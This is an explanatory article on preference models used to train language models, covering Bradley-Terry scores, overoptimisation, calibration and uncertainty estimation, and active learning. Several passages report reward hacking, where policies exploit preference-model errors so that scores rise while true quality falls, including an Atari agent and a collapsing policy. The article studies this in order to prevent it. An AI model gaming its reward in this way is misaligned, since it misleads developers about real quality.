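# Desirable Properties of a Preference Model: Uncertainty Estimates, Transfer, User-Tunability and Interpretability

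## What is a preference model, and why ask for more than accuracy?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system by how much people would prefer them. Developers train it on records of human choices, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers from one. Many papers call it a reward model because its score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward.

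The records begin with a person choosing between two answers. Take a prompt from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 compared pairs, which asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer spends 356 words on factors to consider. The other takes 53 words to reply that it depends on personal preference. Annotators read both and mark the one they prefer. (They did not agree on this pair: Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, use it to illustrate disagreement over length.)

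Comparisons are attractive because nobody has to score either answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used them to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. In some domains people found this easier than giving absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

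### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

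Suppose the model gives the long necklace answer 2.0 and the short one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the long one. Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7.0 and 6.0, but the difference is still 1.0, so the probability is still 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to estimate who will win.

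Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the model scores the long answer 2.0 and the short one 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the long answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the short one. When the model gives the rejected answer the higher score, the loss grows with the gap between the two scores.

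Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss. A score of 7.0 alone is therefore not evidence that an answer is good or that the model is sure. Christiano and colleagues called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and shifted them to average zero before using them. Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, and the formula describes them accurately only to the extent that human choices follow it. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

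### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a preference model leaves the language model as it is. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning the developer changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy, so that it produces high-scoring answers in the first place. The quantity to maximise, in the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is

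average score − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the starting policy seldom gave. The term is called the KL penalty, and λ sets its strength. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, and its KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

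This remains current practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe for training language models, ends with reinforcement learning on 75,815 prompts. An off-the-shelf model gives each answer a single score, and the recipe subtracts a penalty for length.

Why charge the policy for moving at all? The preference model is only an approximation to what people want, and a policy that searches hard for high scores will find the places where the approximation is wrong. Past some point the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a trick that much later work has copied. Human labels are expensive, so they let one large "gold" preference model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller preference models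 of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models and watched the gold score. It went up, then down. For best-of-n the curve fits

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

so the gain grows in proportion to d, the damage in proportion to d squared, and the best stopping point lies at d = α/(2β). Preference models with more parameters or more training data did better. The KL penalty helped less than its popularity suggests: in these runs it worked like stopping early, with no better gold score for a given distance travelled, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

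How far a policy can usefully move from its starting point also depends on how many comparisons the preference model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The paper's experiments, which again use a gold model in place of people, fit the law closely. Because of the logarithm, collecting more data adds little safety. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats.

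### The forms a preference model takes

So far, the preference model has taken one answer and returned one number. Typically it is a language model with a small output layer, or "head", that produces a score instead of text. It takes little compute to run, and reinforcement learning can use its score directly. It also ranks all answers to a prompt in a single order, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C, even if people would prefer C when comparing the two directly.

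A pairwise model reads both answers together and outputs which is better. It is free of that constraint, and it can detect contrasts that two separate readings would miss. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues for this form in open-ended tasks because separate scores limit how finely a system can distinguish answers. However, most reinforcement learning still needs a number for each answer, so a pairwise model requires an extra step to convert comparisons back into numbers.

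The third form is the generative judge, a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict or a score. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, attributes the growing popularity of such judges to the reasoning abilities of recent language models and the finer-grained feedback they allow. A judge may score one answer or compare two, so the forms overlap. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, add an implicit kind, in which developers train the policy directly on the comparisons without building a separate scoring model.

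Rewards based on a program's checks differ from all of these. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs the submitted code against tests. These rewards use no human comparisons and contain no learned taste to exploit, but they still have errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that maths checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. The larger limit is that no program can check whether a reply to someone who froze during a presentation was kind. For tasks like that, developers still need some model of what people prefer.

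### Where accuracy falls short

The standard measure of a preference model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. It is a sensible first check, because a model that ranks answers no better than a coin toss is useless. But accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much, and it covers only the pairs in the test set.

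During reinforcement learning, the preference model scores the policy's own answers, which change as training goes on. Benchmark pairs instead contain answers that other models wrote earlier. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy on such a benchmark can mislead when the two sets of answers differ. Even a change of prompts seems to matter. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected mostly unpublished human prompts, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the new test offering four answers instead of two, which lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%.

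The same team then tested whether accuracy predicts usefulness. For best-of-n it does: across 113 preference models, the benchmark score and the quality of the best of 16 answers had a correlation of 0.87. The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Among 17 models, the lowest scorers produced worse policies, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about the same result, and some top scorers barely helped. The starting point mattered most. Results dropped sharply when the preference model and the policy were trained from two different fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama model, even though both versions shared the same base. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite but "not sufficient". Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies.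 In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter preference model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while one with 72 billion parameters kept lengths much more stable.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. A model can rank every answer correctly yet give almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The policy then learns very little, because no likely answer scores much higher than the others. Razin and colleagues prove that training slows down as the variance of those scores shrinks, and that a policy can learn far more slowly from a perfectly accurate model than from an inaccurate one. The second proof covers a simplified kind of policy, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it. Some wrong rankings also do more harm than others. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score for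 an answer the policy almost never gives does little harm, and that scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. When they weighted errors by harm, the resulting measure usually correlated better with the final policy's performance than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Gaps also matter because some pairs have no right order. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good, and a model that strongly prefers one of them has learned something false. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this error. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On these pairs, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a widely used preference model, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.76. The average was only slightly higher, at 0.84, on pairs where annotators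 agreed on a winner.

People hold opposite views on some pairs. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Little of it was due to carelessness, as more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. The common practice is to train on the majority vote. If three annotators out of four want the short necklace answer, the fourth person's vote disappears from the data, and a model that agrees with the majority counts as simply correct. The preference models that Zhang and colleagues trained predicted about as decisive a winner on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even when the training data kept every annotator's vote. The Bradley-Terry formula is only partly responsible, since it can express an even split with two equal scores. The underlying problem is the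 use of one scale for everybody. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, traces the single score to a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires preferences to be complete and consistent. The lecture objects that real preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions "squashed into one number".

Finally, a judge can rank replies correctly for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that rightly prefers the sympathetic reply about that failed presentation to the clinical one, but cites the bullet points as its reason. They took two generative judges with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1 against 74.7, 87.9 against 88.5, 65.2 against 65.1) and trained the same policy against each. One policy kept improving, while the other collapsed even as its reward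 kept rising. On the first benchmark, the judge behind the collapse had given an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for the other. The judges' accuracy therefore did not predict the collapse. The experiment does not establish that bad reasons caused it, because it compared only two judges, and another language model both wrote the reference reasons and did the marking.

### The wish list

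The idea that a preference model should do more than rank predates today's chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a DeepMind research agenda for learning a model of the user's intentions from feedback and then training an agent against it. One of the paper's figures shows the danger of this approach, as an Atari agent's score from a frozen preference model climbs while its true game score falls sharply. The paper lists having the model express uncertainty, "another desirable feature", among the possible remedies and gives two uses for it. The system could request human feedback on the cases it would learn most from, and it could defer to a human or act cautiously on inputs unlike its training data.

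Other items on the list appear in the agenda under different names. Leike and colleagues want a model that stays accurate in situations the agent has never visited, but admit that they know of no principled way to get one. They propose conditioning rewards on instructions in natural language, so that one model could serve many goals. They also expect the preference model to be easier to interpret and debug than the policy, on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They deliberately leave out the large question of whose preferences the model should learn and how to weigh one person's against another's. Their instructions specify tasks, and later work added adjustment to different people.

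Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, listed the four properties together in a post on the blog Interconnects after the release of GPT-4. He wrote that a preference model that was good in both the social and technical senses would have "uncertainty, specific transfer properties, user-tunability, interpretability, etc." Many of the techniques were well known, he added, but developers had left them out because they lacked "end-goal signal", meaning that they did not visibly improve the finished product. Better preference models might even lower benchmark results while reducing harm to some groups. Outsiders could hardly check this. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that very little public information existed on what these models could do or how to evaluate them.

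Lambert's wishes are too vague for a developer to tell whether a given model meets them. Each therefore needs a test that a model could fail. A developer can run the four tests below without training a policy, so passing them does not prove that a policy trained with the model will be better.

A preference model is calibrated if, among held-out pairs where it gives one response a probability of about 80%, people prefer that response about 80% of the time, and likewise at other probabilities. Suppose two models both rank 80 pairs in 100 correctly, but one always gives 80% to the response it ranks higher and the other always gives 99%. They are equally accurate, but only the first is calibrated. A harder test is whether a model can separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise in human judgements, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic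 uncertainty comes from the limits of the training data and should shrink as relevant examples are added. A single probability of 50% could reflect either, which is one reason developers use ensembles, sets of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

To test transfer, we train the model on one kind of data, such as English chat, and evaluate it on another, such as code or Swahili. The model passes if it ranks the new pairs nearly as well as a model trained for them, or if it reaches that level with clearly fewer new labels than a model without the earlier training. It fails if its accuracy on the new task is near chance, however well it did on the old one, or if its advantage disappears as soon as the comparison model gets the same number of labels.

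User-tunability means that a developer can adapt the model to a user without changing its weights, by giving it an instruction, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a few of the user's past choices. The model should rank the 53-word necklace answer first for someone who wants brevity and the 356-word one first for someone who wants a full discussion. The ranking should change where the request is relevant and stay the same elsewhere. A model fails if it ignores the request, and it also fails if it ranks a false short answer above a true long one because the user likes brevity.

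An explanation of a preference model's verdict should predict what the model will do. Sounding sensible is too weak a test of interpretability, since the bullet-point explanation passes it. If the model really preferred the sympathetic reply for its bullet points, rewriting that reply as plain prose should weaken or reverse the preference, and making it colder while keeping the bullets should matter much less. If the score doesn't change as the explanation implies, the explanation is wrong about the model, even if it describes the answer accurately.

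## Can a preference model tell how sure it is?

An ordinary preference model already gives a probability for every pair, such as the 73% chance that a person prefers the long necklace answer to the short one. But people might choose the long answer much less than 73% of the time on pairs like this one. Even if the 73% is correct, you can't tell from it whether people disagree or the model has seen too few similar pairs.

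### Two reasons for predicting 50%

Suppose a developer trains five preference models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then gives all five a new pair. If they all return 50%, the pair is probably a toss-up, in which case more labels won't change the result. If they return 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the spread shows that the training data wasn't enough to determine the answer. More labels on similar pairs should bring the predictions closer together.

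A standard formula splits the total uncertainty into these two parts. If p is the probability that a model gives,

total variance = variance of p across the models + average of p × (1 − p)

The first term is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. With five answers of 50%, they are 0 and 0.25. With the spread-out answers, they are 0.08 and 0.17, which again add up to 0.25. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, applies this decomposition to preference pairs.

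The split is only as reliable as the ensemble. If the five models are too alike, they can all return 50%, or all return 95%, on a pair that none of them has learned anything about. Disagreement among the models is therefore good evidence that the data left the answer open, but agreement is weaker evidence that the data settled it.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states that single-score Bradley-Terry models "provide no uncertainty". This is true of epistemic uncertainty but too strong for aleatoric uncertainty, since two equal scores do express an even split. The paper also argues that the labels hurt calibration, because a pair on which 51% of people favour one answer and a pair on which 99% do can both enter the data as a plain win. It proposes recording the strength of each preference and training on that.

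### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A developer sorts held-out pairs into bins by the probability the model gives to the response it ranks higher. Within each bin, the developer compares the average probability with the share of pairs in which people did prefer that response. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average probability|

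Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs.

| Model's probability | Pairs | People preferred that response | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 55% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 300 | 66% | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 85% | 300 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.072. The model is overconfident, and most so where its probabilities are highest.

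A low ECE is easy to get. The model in the table ranks 69.3% of pairs correctly, so a model that gave 69.3% for every pair would have an ECE of zero but couldn't tell easy pairs from hard ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore report ECE but don't use it to choose between methods. They rely on measures such as the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people preferred the response and 0 if they didn't. The model in the table and the constant 69.3% both score 0.213, so the model's overconfidence has cancelled out everything it gained by separating easy pairs from hard ones. If the developer replaced each probability in the first column with the observed share, the Brier score would fall to 0.205.

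That correction would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any adjustment that keeps probabilities in the same order doesn't affect the quality of the ranking, so good ranking is no evidence of good calibration. They also warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), reports that methods with good overall calibration are often poor at separating right from wrong answers to a single question. This matters for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

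### An early test at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked the calibration of preference models for a chat assistant. They grouped held-out pairs of responses by the gap between their two scores and compared each group's accuracy with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the prediction very well. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied.

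If scores are calibrated, a given rise in reward during reinforcement learning predicts how often people will prefer the new policy to the old one. Bai and colleagues say this holds only if the users resemble the crowdworkers who supplied the labels and the scores stay within the range covered by the calibration study.

The preference model's confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar text. Bai and colleagues tested the model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it got 86% right, against a mean human score of 75% reported by another team. But it was confidently wrong on three honesty comparisons. In all three, the better answer admitted ignorance, while the worse one was polished and misleading. In the worst case, somebody asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other claims to have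 searched the web and says that there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs at least 250. In fact there are 538, and a candidate needs 270. The preference model strongly favoured the second answer. This may be because Anthropic researchers had written that answer by hand, whereas all the training answers came from language models. The model's output, a single probability, did not show that the text was unfamiliar.

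High scores were also less reliable. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Part of this drop is expected, because two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model's accuracy should then be close to 50%. But excellent answers were also rare in the training data and harder to tell apart, and they report that the models become less calibrated at higher scores. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards these high scores. To test the effect, they trained two preference models on separate halves of the data and trained a policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave it higher scores.

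Some papers use "calibrated" in another sense. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces an answer's score with its rank among answers that a reference policy gives to the same prompt. If an answer scores higher than 90 out of 100 such samples, its calibrated reward is 0.90, with a tie counting as half a win. Ranks put all prompts on a common scale, and the paper reports that using them reduces the exploitation of errors in the preference model. But the 0.90 describes how the preference model orders answers, not how often people would prefer this one, and a model that judges answers poorly will also rank them poorly.

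### Estimating what the model has not learned

Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty give each answer a score r and an uncertainty u, and build an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The developer chooses β, and a larger β makes the intervals wider. If the necklace answers score 2.0 and 1.0, each with an uncertainty of 0.3, and β is 2, their intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6. The largest plausible gap is then 2.2 and the smallest is −0.2, so the 73% becomes a range from 45% to 90%. Because the range extends below 50%, people may prefer the short answer. Developers want such ranges mainly to choose which pairs to send to annotators, or to lower the reward for answers with uncertain scores.

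The methods differ in how they compute u. The most direct method is a full ensemble. The developer trains several complete preference models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different random samples of the comparisons, and uses the standard deviation of their scores as u. Training and running five large models takes about five times as much compute as one, which is why versions that use less compute exist.

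One of these is an adapter ensemble. Its members share one language model with frozen weights, and each adds its own small set of trainable matrices to the layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. *RewardUQ* used eight members. A head ensemble takes even less compute. The language model processes each answer once and turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and many small networks, called heads, each convert that embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads with two layers each. Because the heads all receive the same input, they can easily end up alike, so the training loss includes a term that keeps each head close to its own random starting point.

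Dropout makes an ensemble out of one model by setting a different random part of the model's internal values to zero on each pass, so 20 passes over the same answer yield 20 scores. The version in *RewardUQ* scores answers without a separate preference model. It bases the score on how much more likely the answer is under a policy trained directly on the comparisons than under the starting policy.

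A Bayesian linear head needs no ensemble. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. The method approximates the whole range of plausible weights with a bell curve around the best fit. If z is an answer's embedding and d is the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers in a training pair, then

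u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + the sum of d dᵀ over all training pairs

λ is a constant that sets how tightly the weights cluster around zero before training, and I is the identity matrix. u is small when the answer's features often differed between the two answers in training pairs, and large when they seldom did. Flipping a label changes the sign of d but not d dᵀ, so for given embeddings, u depends on which pairs people compared, not on which answers they chose. (A fuller version gives more weight to close calls, but *RewardUQ* omits this weighting to save computation.) *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* lists ensembles and a Bayesian last layer as two practical options. It describes the Bayesian last layer as especially interesting because its uncertainty follows a bell curve, which suits the paper's formula for a cautious reward.

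All these methods aim to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) also estimated aleatoric uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. They trained a model on ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each. Where ratings of similar answers vary, a larger standard deviation fits the data better, so the model learns to predict one. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models and took the largest gap between the models' scores.

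Both uncertainty measures rose on numerical calculations, which Lou and colleagues used as a stand-in for unfamiliar data because language models were weak at them. On 2,000 held-out prompts, scores with low uncertainty were more accurate. But if the predicted spread were purely aleatoric, it would reflect disagreement among raters and should not grow just because the material is unfamiliar. Lou and colleagues accept that the two sources of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart. They also found that, of two ways of training from the same preference model, the one with the higher RewardBench score (92.9 versus 91.7) gave worse estimates of uncertainty.

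### How an arbitrary constant can fake disagreement

The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores does no harm in a single model, but it can make an ensemble's statistics misleading. Suppose one model scores the two necklace answers 2.0 and 1.0 and another scores them 7.0 and 6.0. The models agree completely about how much better the first answer is, but the standard deviation of the scores for each answer is about 3.5, which would suggest that the ensemble is very uncertain. The lowest score in the ensemble, which a cautious developer might use as the reward, would come from the first model for both answers, only because its constant is lower. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the constant can differ for every prompt, and that the minimum and the median are then meaningless.

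Statisticians have long known that Bradley-Terry scores need an extra condition to pin them down, and Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, study a general class of such conditions. *Helping or Herding?* adds a mild one to the training loss:

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

with η a small positive number. The penalty is zero when the two scores add up to zero, so both models in the example would move to 0.5 and −0.5. The gap stays the same, and the false disagreement is gone. *RewardUQ* calls this centring step crucial and often overlooked. Its own search for the best settings was less emphatic, and switched the penalty off in the head ensembles for three of the ten base models. In all three it kept the term that holds the heads near their starting points, which may do some of the same work.

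The Bayesian head has a version of the same problem. Any feature shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out of d, so training cannot reduce the uncertainty about its weight. That uncertainty still adds to u for a single answer, though it is irrelevant to which answer people prefer. Replacing z with the difference between two embeddings removes it from u.

This points to the second remedy, modeling the pair directly. A model that takes both answers as input and returns one probability has no separate scores and therefore no constant. *CAMEL* (2026) does this by comparing the probabilities a generative judge assigns to the two possible verdicts, A and B. An ensemble of such models would disagree only about the preference itself. However, reinforcement learning usually needs a number for each answer, which these models don't provide.

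### RewardUQ compares the methods

Most earlier studies used one method without comparing it to others, so there was little basis for choosing between them. *RewardUQ* compared four methods under the same conditions: head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It started from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapter ensembles and dropout took a lot of compute, so the comparison includes them only for models with up to 4 billion parameters.

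The team tuned every method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons labeled using AI feedback. They discarded settings with poor calibration and kept the best of the rest. They also trained each method on two other datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested everything on RewardBench.

To rank the methods they needed a single number that rewards justified confidence. They count a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. If T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them, the ranking score is

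CT / (T + 0.2 × F) − CF / (F + 0.2 × T)

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident on 60 of the correct pairs and 6 of the wrong ones, its ranking score is 60/84 − 6/36, or 0.55. If it is confident on every pair, it scores 0.40. If it is confident on only 40 correct pairs and 4 wrong ones, it scores 0.37, which is lower than if it were confident on every pair. The formula sets how much caution is worth, and someone who mainly fears confident mistakes might rank the methods differently. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves such trade-offs.

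The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered most. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble both leave the language model frozen, so they depend on the quality of its embeddings. They did much better starting from a Skywork preference model than from plain Qwen3, where adapter ensembles and dropout beat them. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so according to *RewardUQ* it could probably have obtained better estimates without changing its method. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size because larger models were more often confident when wrong.

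The methods differed less in calibration, with ECE mostly below 0.10. The team also checked the intervals with an error measure that counts only cases where the observed share falls outside the predicted range. This error was usually below 0.04, but it jumped for the head ensemble on the largest plain Qwen3 model. Very wide intervals can easily keep the error low, so the measure is meaningful only alongside a score that rewards confidence.

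*RewardUQ* deliberately did not use any of the models in reinforcement learning, in order to evaluate the uncertainty estimates without the many other influences on a training run. Its ranking therefore applies to a fixed benchmark and does not show which method would stay most reliable on answers from a changing policy.

### How well calibrated are generative judges?

A developer can estimate a generative judge's confidence from the probability of its verdict, as *CAMEL* does, or by asking the judge to state it as a number. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trains a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal values.

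Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the confidence judges stated was significantly higher than their accuracy. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten leading models whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the judge had been "consistently overconfident" in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. The table gives the calibration error for seven of the ten models, using bins of equal size.

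| Judge | Plain prompt | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, and the debate alone hardly changed calibration. Newer models were not consistently better calibrated. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 both had larger calibration errors than their predecessors, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. But the longer prompt, with both the warning and the debate, raised the newer models' accuracy by 0.7 points on average, while it lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8.

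Hsiao also compared stated confidence with the older practice of calculating a score from token probabilities, using ratings of summaries. On questions where human raters disagreed, token probabilities performed better for GPT models before GPT-5, while stated confidence performed better for the GPT-5 generation. Developers may not have much choice between the two, because Claude models have never given outside users token probabilities, Gemini stopped providing them with version 3.0 Pro, and recent GPT models provide them only in some configurations.

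A developer can correct an overconfident judge's confidence estimates with a simple formula fitted on labelled examples, but the correction may not suit the next task. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 judges and eight tasks, ranging from arithmetic to summarising. A standard two-parameter correction fitted on one task did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another. A one-parameter correction fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. These percentages are rough, because each test used only 24 items and 12 of the 13 judges were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. The need for labels is more certain, because Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples alone.

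Training a policy creates a new task of this kind at every step. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at the startup FuturixAI, measured calibration during such training. They tested the company's own judge, a 27-billion-parameter language model with an extra output layer that returns the probability that a maths answer is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and then used it as the reward for a small policy. The judge's ECE was 0.074 across 25,600 answers from that policy, compared with 0.141 when they read the probability from the verdict tokens of the same underlying language model.

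Calibration was worse on harder problems. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge assigned an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge was also overconfident on code, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 passed the tests. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled code answers reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

For comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function to each answer's score from an ordinary preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The results averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. This gap mostly confirms that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability, rather than showing that the model is grossly overconfident. On two benchmarks built from preference comparisons, and with the same 100 calibration labels, the Skywork model had much better Brier scores than the company's judge, for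 example 0.079 against 0.160 on RM-Bench.

Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy solved 76.8% of problems on a standard maths test after training with the calibrated judge, compared with 75.5% after training with the verdict-token version, a difference within the noise of a single run. In 57% of cases, the policy's eight attempts at a problem were all right or all wrong, so it could learn little from either judge. The questions also had known correct answers, so the judge could be checked 25,600 times. No comparable measurement exists for matters of taste, where each check would need several people.

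## Do uncertainty estimates reduce the human labels needed?

Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 human comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. Many of these comparisons barely improve a preference model because it could already predict the answer. Active learning aims to collect only the informative ones. A developer trains a preference model on a small batch of labels, uses it to choose the next pairs for annotators, retrains it with their answers, and repeats. The method succeeds if the model reaches a given quality with fewer labels than it would need from randomly chosen pairs.

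### How to choose the next pair

The simplest rule is to choose the pair on which the model is least confident, meaning its probability is closest to 50%. This takes only one model, but it wastes labels on true ties. Suppose five preference models all give 50% for the two necklace answers, but 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% for another pair. The average for the other pair is 73%, so the rule picks the necklace pair, even though the models would learn more from a label on the other pair, where they disagree.

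With an ensemble, the developer can instead choose the pair with the greatest variance among the models' probabilities. The variance is 0 for the necklace pair and about 0.04 for the other, so annotators get the other pair. Some studies use the expected information gain instead:

information gain = entropy of the average probability − average entropy of the models' probabilities

Entropy measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 1 bit if the probability of a yes is 50%, and 0 bits if that probability is 0% or 100%. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the necklace pair and 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16 bits for the other pair.

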